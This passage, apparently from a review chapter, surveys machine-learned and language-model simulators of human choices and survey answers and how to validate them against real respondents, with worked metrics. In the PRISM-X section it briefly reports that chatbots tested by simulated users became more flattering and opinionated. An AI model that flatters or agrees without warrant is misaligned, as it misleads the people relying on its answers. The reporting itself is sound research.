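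With this much data, researchers could ask which assumptions of the classic theories make their predictions less accurate. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analysed 9,831 of the problems. They began with expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is Σ u(xᵢ)pᵢ, where xᵢ is a payoff, pᵢ its probability and u a utility function. A neural network learned the shape of u from the choices, whereas earlier theorists had proposed particular formulas for it. They then removed one restriction after another.

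| Model | Majority choice predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned u | 81.4% |
| The same with learned distortions of probability | 82.3% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |
| Mixture of classic theories | 84.2% |

The largest improvement came from no longer giving each gamble a value of its own. The unconstrained network takes all the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles and returns a choice probability, so how attractive one gamble is can depend on the other. In the mixture model, two small networks take both gambles as input and determine how to blend two utility functions and two ways of distorting probabilities. If one gamble is better in every respect, the model uses a fixed choice probability instead. The mixture model predicted choices on new problems about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data.

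In 2021, the unconstrained network predicted better than all the existing theories, including BEAST, once it had enough data. But Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* that BEAST-GB, the hybrid of BEAST and decision trees that had won CPC18, predicts better on two large datasets than networks trained on extensive data. So theory is still useful, at least for gambles, even when there are thousands of recorded questions.

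A learned model also reproduces the carelessness of the people whose answers it was trained on. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that networks trained on choices13k predicted laboratory participants poorly, and networks trained on laboratory data predicted choices13k poorly. The two datasets differed most clearly on pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. The share of people choosing the better gamble was nearly always between 84% and 100% in the laboratory data, but ranged from 62% to 97% in choices13k.

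Thomas and colleagues then took the network trained on laboratory data and assumed that 27.6% of the online participants guessed. For everyone else, they multiplied the log odds by 0.62. This amounts to adding a lapse rate λ of 0.276 and reducing β by 38%. The two changes removed more than half of the gap between the two networks' errors on choices13k. A network trained directly on choices13k contains this noise too, but has no λ or β that a researcher could reset to imitate more careful respondents.

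### Language models trained on experiments

A language model accepts any question that can be put into words, whereas a network for gambles can only answer questions about gambles. Researchers can fine-tune a language model by continuing its training on human answers. *Cognitive model priors* can also serve as a first stage for language models. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes pretraining them on 20,000 choices labelled by BEAST.

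*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a much broader dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments on subjects such as politics, economics and psychology. Each example gives the model a participant's demographic profile, the text the participant read and a question with a yes-or-no or numerical answer. The model learns to produce the participant's answer by minimizing cross-entropy loss. An AI agent wrote the code that converted the original files. Its automatic checks confirmed that the code ran and produced output, but not that it matched every answer to the right question.

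The researchers trained on 170 experiments and tested on the other 40. They measured accuracy for individuals as 100% minus the average distance between predicted and actual answers, with distance expressed as a percentage of the answer scale. They compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no question, it equals the difference in the share of "yes" answers, so 70% against 60% gives 0.10. Qwen2.5-14B is an openly available language model with 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is a larger commercial one.

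| Model | Individual accuracy | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untuned | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untuned, reasoning before it answers | 72.7% | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on answers | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on contrasts between people | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 73.2% | 0.161 |
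| Human answers, resampled | – | 0.125 |

Fine-tuning on answers reduced the distance between the model's distributions and people's by 26%, closing about two thirds of the gap between the untuned model and the resampled human data. But the untuned model was a weak starting point, since its distributions were no closer to people's than uniform guessing. Asking the untuned model to reason first achieved most of the improvement without training. The fine-tuned model's distance was only 6% smaller than that of GPT-4o given five examples.

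At the same time, accuracy for individuals fell. Kolluri and colleagues explain this with an example in which ten men of the same age answer the same question. Five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. A model that draws its answers from exactly this distribution scores 54% on their measure, while one that always answers 1 scores 60%. GPT-4o's answers did cluster in this way, with a standard deviation of 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.192 for people and 0.195 for a smaller fine-tuned model. But this effect can't be the whole explanation, because on the real test data, always giving the middle answer scored higher than drawing from the distribution in only 30% of cases.

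Their other training method takes two participants who answered the same question differently and trains the model to rate the first participant's own answer above the other's. This produced the best individual accuracy, although the gain was just 1.1 points, and moved the distribution only about half as far towards the human one as ordinary fine-tuning did. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore the better choice for realistic totals, unless the researcher mainly wants to tell people apart.

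All these figures are for entirely new experiments. Predictions improved much more when the model had trained on other conditions of the same experiment. In that case, the distance for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell by 71%.

### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is the best-known attempt to cover human choice in general with one model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They trained it on Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments that they rewrote as text. The experiments cover memory, learning and planning as well as decisions, so only some of the choices reveal preferences.

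The researchers left the original model's parameters unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. They calculated the loss only on the words that represent human responses, so that training would not also reward the model for predicting the instructions.

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the untuned Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. At these losses, the models typically gave a person's actual response a probability of 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively. Centaur predicted better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also predicted better than the untuned Llama when the researchers changed a task's story, added an option or moved to logical reasoning, which they had left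 out of the training data.

In most of these tests, Centaur receives a participant's real earlier choices and predicts the next one. A synthetic respondent has only the earlier choices it generated itself. Binz and colleagues tested this harder case in three tasks. In one, a choice between two slot machines with unknown payouts, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another, the simulated runs showed the same mix of learning strategies as the human population, including people at both extremes. Three tasks are few for a model intended for any experiment, and none of them tests whether a simulated person keeps the same preferences across a long questionnaire.

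The strongest criticism for this purpose is in Liu and Ding's *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), which argues that Centaur doesn't understand task instructions. A model can often predict people's choices without using the instructions. For example, people tend to return to a slot machine that has just paid out, so their earlier choices may be enough to predict the next one. But if the instructions change from "choose the better reply" to "choose the worse reply", people reverse their answers, and the predictions of a model that relies on earlier choices don't change to match. Centaur's success with new stories and tasks is some evidence against this criticism, but it isn't conclusive, because earlier choices can help there too. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the Centaur researchers had not replied to its questions about the criticism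 by publication.

Other critics doubt that Centaur works like a human mind. According to a news article in Science (2025), they point out that it can recall far more digits than people can and respond faster. *Centaur: A model without a theory* welcomes Psych-101 as a resource but disputes that the model contributes to a theory of cognition. The lack of a theory is a minor problem here because a synthetic respondent doesn't need to explain the mind. Superhuman memory is more serious because a respondent that remembers every earlier answer may contradict itself less often than a person would, which would make elicitation look easier than it is.

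### Fitting a learned model to one person

If the input contains only demographic details, two people with the same profile get the same probabilities for every question. To simulate particular people, the model needs information that distinguishes them.

Putting a person's past answers in the prompt requires no further training for each new person. During training, the model predicts each answer from the ones before it, with the loss

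−Σ ln q(yₜ | xₜ, x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

This rewards the model for using information from a person's earlier answers. In the divided population from the 70/30 example, the model would initially give A a 70% probability, then raise it to almost 100% after seeing the person choose A once on the same question. In the undecided population, the probability would stay at 70%.

When the simulator runs on its own, its first answers influence its later ones. If it starts without any past answers and happens to draw B, that answer enters the prompt, and the model then simulates somebody who prefers B. The elicitation method's first questions have then partly created the preferences that the method is supposed to discover. Starting each simulated person with real recorded answers, which the elicitation method never sees, would reduce this problem.

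Another option is to learn a short list of numbers, or vector, for each person. In a simple version,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−vⱼ · (f(A) − f(B))))

where f(A) is a list of features that a network computes for option A, and vⱼ contains person j's weights for them. If A is ahead by 1 on one feature and behind by 0.5 on another, someone with weights of 2 and 1 chooses A 82% of the time, and someone with weights of 0.5 and 3 chooses it 27% of the time. Everyone's answers help to train f, so a new person needs only enough answers to estimate the weights. A penalty for straying from the average can stabilise them, as with the individual β values earlier.

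Online shops use similar methods to predict how a customer will rate a product, and *PsychFM* (2020) compares that task to predicting a person's next gamble. CPC18 had a separate contest for predicting how particular people would choose in problems when competitors had seen only other people's answers to those problems.

A third technique starts with the group's model and continues training on one person's answers, which gives each person a separate copy of the parameters. Peterson and colleagues did this with their mixture of theories. The mean squared error on each participant's other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory fitted in the same way. This is a modest improvement, and predictions of a person's choice frequency are still off by about 24 percentage points. With few answers per person, the copy can easily fit chance variation in them, so the training has to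 stop early or keep the parameters close to the group's.

### Scoring without a true utility

A learned simulator has no explicit utilities to compare a method's estimates with. One could recover utility gaps from its choice probabilities using the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the log-odds equal β times the gap, but only if the probabilities are consistent with each other. If a simulator chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the rule implies that it chooses A over C 84% of the time. A learned model might choose A over C only 60% of the time, or even choose C more often, and then no set of utilities reproduces all three probabilities.

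The unconstrained gamble network can produce such patterns because it never calculates a separate value for each gamble. Researchers could require a network to do so and treat the values as true utilities. But in the study by Peterson and colleagues, dropping this requirement produced the largest gain in accuracy, so restoring it would make the simulator less like people. Individual vectors don't solve the problem either, because they have the same scale problem as β. Doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it changes no answer.

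The researcher must therefore score the elicited result by choices. One way is to set aside some questions and compare the elicitation method's predicted probabilities with the simulator's. If the simulator chooses A 70% of the time and the method predicts 80%, the expected cross-entropy is 0.64. The lowest possible value is 0.61, so the forward divergence is 0.03. Because the simulator's probabilities are known, the researcher can calculate this score exactly, without sampling any answers.

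For a method meant to support a decision, the researcher can instead have the simulator choose between the option the method recommends and several alternatives. In the heart transplant study, for instance, the simulator would compare the recommended policy with other policies. The resulting win rate shows how often the simulated person prefers the recommendation but not how much better it is.

Both scores treat the simulator's choices as correct, including any that come from carelessness or bias. A method that learns to predict the guessing in choices13k would score better than one that ignores it, even though guesses are not evidence of what people want. Choices by real people, like the ten extra answers from each transplant participant, don't have the simulator's errors, but they still include human errors. They also exist only for questions those people were asked, and an elicitation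 method may recommend an option that no participant saw.

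## Testing the simulator on people it was not fitted to

A simulator can match the answers used to fit it partly by reproducing their chance variation, which new answers won't share. Researchers therefore fit the simulator to only some of the human answers and measure how well it predicts the rest. The choice of which answers to leave out of the fitting affects what the test can show.

### Four ways to hold data out

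| Held out | How to split the records | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| New answers from known people | Remove some of each person's answers | The simulator has learned these people's preferences |
| New people | Remove everything that some people answered | It also describes others in the same population |
| New questions | Remove every answer to some questions | It can handle questions missing from the log |
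| A new questioning procedure | Test on questions chosen in a different way | It can replace people when another method asks |

Holding out single answers is the easiest test to pass. If the log contains the same pair twice, one answer may be in the fitting data and the other in the test, and the simulator only has to repeat an answer it was fitted to.

To test a simulator on held-out people, the researcher has to split the recorded answers by person, so that each person's answers are either all used for fitting or all held out. To simulate a particular new person, the researcher can show the simulator some of that person's answers and score it on the rest. Centaur's main test used new people but not new experiments.

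New questions are usually harder for a simulator than new people, as Kolluri and colleagues found with entirely new experiments. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports one result for new people in 25 domains that the training covered and another for four domains that it didn't. A question that is absent from the fitting data may still not be new to a language model, because its original training data may have included the published results.

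*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement with people in one setting doesn't guarantee agreement in a related one. It cites a study of 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A test limited to well-known effects would have missed this discrepancy.

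### Why elicitation needs a test of the procedure

The last row of the table matters most for testing elicitation methods. Many of these methods are adaptive, meaning they choose each question based on earlier answers. An answer is most informative when the method can't predict it. Under the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1, the information an answer provides about the utility gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. This is 0.25 when the gap is 0 and only 0.02 when it is 4. Adaptive methods therefore tend to ask about options the person values almost equally, and the log may contain few such questions.

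Suppose the log consists of random pairs of options with utilities spread evenly between 0 and 10, so about 10% of the pairs have a utility gap below 0.5. Suppose also that people split evenly on these close pairs, while a simulator picks the first option 75% of the time but answers all other questions exactly as people do. This error raises the average cross-entropy on the log by only 0.014. If an adaptive method devotes 80% of its questions to close pairs, the increase is 0.115, about eight times as much.

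Each answer also determines the next question, so one wrong answer early on may lead to questions that the real person would never have been asked. Testing the simulator on a log of unrelated questions can't show how well it answers these.

Researchers can get a rough idea of a simulator's accuracy by scoring close and easy questions in the log separately. For a proper test, they would use the method to question real people, give the simulator the same questions and compare the answers. The heart transplant study produced suitable records because each of its 26 participants answered ten random questions as well as the method's own. Researchers could fit a simulator to the answers to the random questions and test it on the answers to the method's questions, although 260 answers are enough to fit only a simple simulator.

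### Measuring the error

Suppose 100 held-out people each answer four questions, and a simulator states a probability for each.

| Question | Simulator's probability of A | People who chose A | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10% | 30% | 0.76 |

The simulator's log loss (average cross-entropy) over the four questions is 0.70, slightly worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for each answer. The simulator gives the higher probability to the majority's choice every time, but it scores badly because it is overconfident. Predicting the human shares exactly would give 0.60, the lowest possible value.

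A probability-calibration curve plots the observed shares against the stated probabilities. If the simulator's probability calibration is perfect, all points lie on the diagonal. In this example, the observed share was 80% when the stated probability was 95%, and 30% when it was 10%, so the curve is too flat, as it would be if β were too high. With more questions, researchers group those with similar stated probabilities and plot one point per group.

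A good calibration curve doesn't guarantee a useful simulator. People chose A in 60% of all answers here, so a simulator that predicted 60% for every question would have perfect probability calibration. Its log loss would also be lower, at 0.67, but its predictions wouldn't show which questions made people more likely to choose A.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the probabilities, not their size. Questions 2 and 3 are in opposite orders in the simulator's ranking and the people's. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a question's two ranks and n is the number of questions. Here it is 0.8. Kendall's tau is the share of question pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so tau is 0.67. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and a random order scores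 0 on average.

Other measures compare the distributions of answers. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, which is 0.20 for question 2. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance suits quantities such as the length of a conversation. It is the largest gap, at any length, between the share of people and the share of simulated users who have stopped by then. If 60% of people and 20% of simulated users stop within three turns, the distance is at least 0.40.

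The forward Kullback-Leibler divergence penalises a simulator for missing answers that people give, and the backward divergence is large when the simulator gives answers that people rarely give. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is sensitive to both errors. It measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, then takes the mean of the results.

In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on four tasks. They found that adding details to the simulated people's profiles generally made predictions for individuals more accurate, but sometimes moved the simulated totals further from the real ones.

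### The human ceiling

The usual upper limit for predicting an individual's answers is how often that person repeats them when asked again. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues, who built simulated people from in-depth interviews with 1,000 participants. The simulations predicted the participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

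The interval between the two rounds of answers affects this figure. If it is short, people may remember their earlier answers, which makes the ceiling too high and the simulator look worse than it is. If it is long, people may change their minds, which lowers the ceiling and makes the simulator look better.

The rate at which people repeat their own answers isn't a strict upper limit on a simulator's accuracy either. Under the assumptions described earlier, the 82% self-agreement in the Twin-2K-500 survey means that people give their usual answer 90% of the time. A program that always gave the usual answer would match 90% of new answers, more than the 82% people match themselves, because their answers vary randomly on both occasions and the program's answer doesn't vary. The digital twins' accuracy of 72% is 88% of the 82% ceiling and 80% of the 90% ceiling. The lower ceiling is appropriate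 for a simulator that is meant to be as inconsistent as the person.

### Accurate totals and inaccurate individuals

The PRISM-X experiment by Kirk and colleagues shows that results for totals and individuals can differ widely. The researchers prompted GPT-4o with the participants' profiles but didn't fit it to their answers, so the simulator was uncalibrated. The table compares both versions of the simulated user with people, across 1,855 trials from 497 participants.

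| | Simulator read the real conversations | Simulator held its own | People's ratings against their rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human model scores | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Average Kendall's tau | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Same favourite | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

A tau of 0.22 means the simulated user and the participant put about 61% of the pairs of models in the same order, and 0.11 means about 56%. Guessing would match the participant's order on 50% of pairs and identify the favourite 25% of the time.

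The near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each is calculated from only four models. People picked the two fine-tuned models' opening replies as their favourites in 31.8% and 28.5% of trials, and the other two models' replies in 22.0% and 17.7%. A simulator that gave both fine-tuned models one score and the other two a single lower score would have a correlation of 0.94 with these shares.

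Position bias probably accounts for part of the difference between the two levels. When the simulated user held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best in 44.9% of trials and the model in the last position best in 7.2%. People ranked each of the four positions best in between 23.2% and 28.6% of trials. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order in every trial, so the bias helped each model about equally often and largely cancelled in the totals, but it still distorted the individual rankings.

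The simulated users also talked differently from real users, averaging 3.41 on a ten-point scale for flattery and unwarranted agreement, compared with 1.18 for real users. The models they talked to became more flattering and more opinionated than they were with people. A simulator that holds its own conversations can therefore change the behaviour of the system it is meant to test.

The ceiling of 0.57 measures how well each participant's ratings agree with their own ranking of the models, with both based on the same conversations in the same session. It doesn't show how stable preferences are over time. The version that held its own conversations also faced a harder task than this ceiling implies. A fairer comparison would have participants hold a second set of conversations and rank the models again, which would probably give a lower figure.

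Other data suggest that overall results predict individual preferences poorly. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) used the votes of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot replies, to calculate a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each user. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.043. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because each user's ranking is based on far fewer votes than the overall one. The method also matters, since users' rankings diverged less when calculated with the Elo system, which updates scores after each vote.

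### Testing with a different recommender

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators on a questioning procedure that was not in the fitting data. The study collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot's help. About 80% of the shopping tasks went to a good recommender. The rest went to a bad one, which subtly misread requests, brought up irrelevant facts and searched with incomplete product information. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants reported frustration of 0.06 with the good recommender and 0.16 with the bad one.

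The researchers built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. The prompted version received only instructions. The in-context version also received the three most similar human conversations at every turn, and the fine-tuned version was trained on human conversations. For this test, the in-context and fine-tuned versions used only human conversations with the good recommender, and all three versions then talked to the bad one.

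The table gives the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from real shoppers who used the bad recommender. For comparison, the last column gives the distance between two random sets of 300 human conversations with the good recommender.

| Measure | Prompted | In-context | Fine-tuned | People against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Words written | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
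| Stating preferences | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Accepting recommendations | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Average of all 11 measures | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The in-context version was closer to people than the prompted one on 10 of the 11 measures. The fine-tuned version was closer than the prompted one on nine and closer than the in-context one on eight. Training on human conversations therefore made the simulator behave more like people, even with a recommender absent from the training data. However, the average distance from people was still about three times the distance between two groups of people.

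Small differences between simulators may not be reliable here. The version fine-tuned on conversations with both recommenders had an average distance of 0.18 with the bad one, worse than the 0.12 for the version trained without it. Chance in the training or in the generated conversations may explain this. The language model that counted acts such as stating a preference also made some errors.

Meshi and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell human conversations from simulated ones. It was right 99% of the time and gave simulated conversations an average probability of 0.4% of being human. A simpler program that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words was still 92% accurate, so much of the difference is in the wording. The web search study described earlier found almost no link between such a classifier's result and a simulator's ability to rank systems, which suggests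 that a detectable style does not necessarily make a test invalid.

The bad recommender gave poor recommendations, but it didn't concentrate on close comparisons as an adaptive elicitation method would. The experiment therefore tests only one change of procedure, and a simulator that stays accurate under that change could still fail on questions where the respondent is nearly indifferent between the options.

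### A test registered before people answered

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ensured that the language model could not have read the answers it was predicting. They used an annual survey of residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county. For each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, they gave GPT-4.1 the person's demographic profile and 258 answers, and had it answer 22 questions new to the 2026 survey. They registered the predictions and the analysis in July 2026, before anyone had answered, and 1,161 residents then took the survey.

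The researchers ranked the 22 questions by several properties and compared the simulated rankings with the human ones. To estimate a ceiling, they repeatedly split the human sample in two and correlated the rankings from the two halves.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation against people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
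| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time employed and unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The ranking by mean answer was much better than two simple statistical predictions based on the 2025 answers, which reached correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19. The ranking's own correlation is quite uncertain because there were only 22 questions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

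The simulation could still improve on employment, even though its result seems to reach the human ceiling. That ceiling is low because the survey included only 51 unemployed people. Both halves of the sample contain chance variation, while a perfect prediction would contain none. If the noise in the two halves is independent and equally large, a perfect prediction would have a correlation of about √0.55 = 0.74 with either half. The simulation's correlation with one half was 0.51.

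Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model's training data could have included those results. Without these questions, the correlation for mean answers rose to 0.80, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

The simulated answers were much less accurate than the rankings. Their distribution differed significantly from the human one for 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of simulated respondents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. The model also overestimated residents' knowledge, predicting that 4% would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland when the real figure was 56%. Fine-tuning on the 2025 survey raised the correlation for variance from 0.31 to 0.44 but hardly changed the other rankings.

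The 2026 survey drew a new sample of residents, so nobody could compare a simulated person with the real one. The test supports using simulated respondents to choose between survey questions, but it gives no evidence about whether they reproduce an individual's preferences.

### Lost diversity

The average variance of the simulated answers in Baltimore was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for people. A population that varies too little makes elicitation look easier than it is. A guess based on the average person is already nearly right, and a method needs few questions to improve that guess.

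The loss can be severe even when a simulator predicts individual choices well. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* represents the preferences of about 268,000 Amazon reviewers and of simulated reviewers as points in the same space. Even when the simulated reviewers were based on a real user's history, only 4.6% to 9.4% of real users had a simulated one nearby. Simulated reviewers within a group had an average similarity of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means identical tastes, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real users. Their accuracy in ranking products was still 0.72 to 0.85, so measuring accuracy alone would not have detected the low coverage or the excess similarity.

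*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with people who had asked a chatbot for help with coding or writing. The researchers had a language model describe how each user behaved, sorted the descriptions into 500 groups, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. For coding, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from real users ranged from 0.246 for the best simulator to 0.608 for the worst, compared with 0.028 between two matched sets of real users. The gaps were larger for writing. Larger models weren't always better, but combining two simulators that behaved differently came closer to real users than either did alone.

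More detailed descriptions of the simulated people may not help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that richer descriptions made simulated people behave more alike, and that descriptions which worked well in one domain often failed in another.

Simulated answers can also be too varied. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, reproduced 29 studies in which 2,073 people had chosen between designs for websites, apps and other products. GPT-4.1 simulated each audience from a summary of its characteristics. On a scale where 1 means that all designs received equal support, the simulated answers averaged 0.93 and the human ones 0.86, and the simulated favourite matched the human one in 53% of the tasks. Making the simulated answers more random would have moved them further from the human ones, so a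 researcher has to measure the spread of human answers before correcting a simulator's.

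## How much error calibration removes and how much human data it takes

A simulator usually becomes more accurate as researchers fit it to more human answers, but each additional answer helps less than the one before. Researchers can measure this by fitting the simulator to samples of different sizes and plotting its error on answers not used for fitting against the sample size. The curve shows how much error the fitting removes and how many answers that takes. For a fair baseline, they also need to measure the error they would make by using the same human answers directly, without a simulator.

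### The precision of a single β

For a simulator whose only unknown is β, a formula gives the curve. If a person answers n independent questions at a utility gap d and picks the better option with probability p, the standard error of the estimated β is about

SE(β) = 1 / (d √(n p(1 − p)))

The person who picked the better option in 73 of 100 questions at a gap of 1 had an estimated β of 0.99. The standard error is 0.23, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. At a gap of 2, the person would pick the better option 75% of the time if β were at the lower end of this interval and 95% of the time if it were at the upper end. With 1,600 answers, the standard error would be a quarter as large, and these rates would be 85% and 90%.

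The difficulty of the questions matters as much as their number. The table assumes a true β of 1.

| Utility gap | Better option picked | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1,100 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 4,700 |

When two options are nearly tied, everyone is close to guessing. At a gap of 0.1, someone with a β of 0.5 picks the better option 51% of the time and someone with a β of 2 picks it 55% of the time, so telling them apart takes thousands of answers. At a gap of 8, the question is so easy that someone with a β of 1 makes about one mistake in 3,000 answers, so a log without mistakes shows only that β isn't low.

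Adaptive elicitation methods tend to ask about near ties, so their logs are a poor source for estimating β. A researcher who wants to use such a log should add some questions of moderate difficulty.

When wrong utilities or lapses that the model leaves out cause errors in β, more answers only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Estimating β for each person takes far more data than estimating the group average. For one person who answers 20 questions at a gap of 1, the standard error is about 0.5, which is half of β. Suppose 100 people answer 20 questions each and their true β values have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of their estimates then has a standard error of about 0.07. Estimating each person's β that precisely would take about 1,000 answers per person, or 100,000 in total instead of 2,000. Adding people also improves the group average more than asking each person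 more questions. The same 2,000 answers from only 20 people would give a standard error of 0.12, because so few people may not represent the group.

### Curves that level off

When the response model is right, the squared error of β halves each time the number of answers doubles. Simulators built on language models improve more slowly. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, measured this with wine critics' ratings on a scale from 80 to 100. They used a language model to turn the text of each review into a list of numbers and trained a small network to predict the rating from it. The variance of the network's errors closely followed the curve

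Var(error) = 11.06 s^(−0.318) + 2.17

where s is the number of ratings used for training. This gives 4.7 for 100 ratings, 3.4 for 1,000 and 2.9 for 5,000. For comparison, the ratings themselves have a variance of about 10, judging by how much plain averages varied in the same experiments. Training can reduce only the first term, and halving that term takes about nine times as many ratings. The 2.17 remains however many ratings the researchers add. It reflects the critics' own unpredictability and whatever this type of network can't learn.

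A better starting point can reduce the amount of human data needed, as the cognitive model priors did for gambles. But even if the error starts low and falls steeply as data is added, it may still be higher than the plain baseline's.

### Learning how groups differ

Distribution Shift Alignment is a training method designed to beat that baseline. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, start from the observation that fine-tuned models mostly reproduce the sample they were trained on, including its chance variation. In that case a researcher could just as well use the sample. Their method predicts how the answers to one survey question are distributed within small subgroups, each consisting of people who gave identical answers to five or six background questions on matters such as age, sex and politics. It has two stages:

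1. The researchers fine-tune a language model so that its probabilities match the shares of answers in each subgroup of the sample.
2. They then take pairs of subgroups that differ in a single background answer, such as rural instead of urban. From all the pairs with the same difference, they estimate how it shifts the answers along the scale. They apply this shift to the model's prediction for the larger subgroup and train the prediction for the smaller one towards the result.

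The estimate for a small subgroup can thus use data from many others. For example, suppose 60% of urban men, 40% of rural men and 70% of urban women support a policy, but the sample contains hardly any rural women. The odds of support among rural men are 0.44 times those among urban men. Applying the same factor to the odds for urban women gives an estimate of 51% support among rural women.

Huang and colleagues prove that this calculation is exact if each background answer multiplies the odds independently of the others. But the proof assumes that the true shares are known, and the training shifts points on the answer scale instead of multiplying odds, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

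The tests used two rounds of the European Social Survey, the World Values Survey, the Chinese General Social Survey and the China Family Panel Studies, with 20 questions from each. The training samples contained 1,000 to 4,000 people. The full datasets, with about 2,400 to 92,000 people per question, were treated as the true distribution. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from that distribution for three openly available language models.

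| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, without human answers | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| Human sample alone | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the sample | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

For the smallest model, the method removed 87% of the error left by prompting, but the human sample alone, with no language model, would have removed 83%. Compared with using that sample alone, the method reduced the error by 16% to 24%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it by at most 12%, and slightly increased it with Llama.

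Distribution Shift Alignment was also more dependable than ordinary fine-tuning. In each of the five datasets, its estimates were closer to the truth than the human sample's in 94% to 99% of subgroups, compared with 48% to 63% for ordinary fine-tuning. A researcher using ordinary fine-tuning on a particular subgroup could therefore easily get a less accurate estimate than the human sample gives.

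Huang and colleagues report that their method needs 53% to 69% less human data for similar accuracy, but the average errors suggest a smaller saving. A plain sample's error shrinks with the square root of its size, so a 21% lower error, as with the smallest model, corresponds to about 38% fewer answers. The gains became marginal once the training sample was large. The study also didn't include a conventional regression that pools information across subgroups, so part of the saving may not require a language model.

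For questions without any human answers, the method was trained on other questions from the World Values Survey. It lowered the larger Qwen model's distance from 0.088 to 0.051, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.062. The improvement over ordinary fine-tuning was smaller for new populations, where the differences between groups may not match those in the training data.

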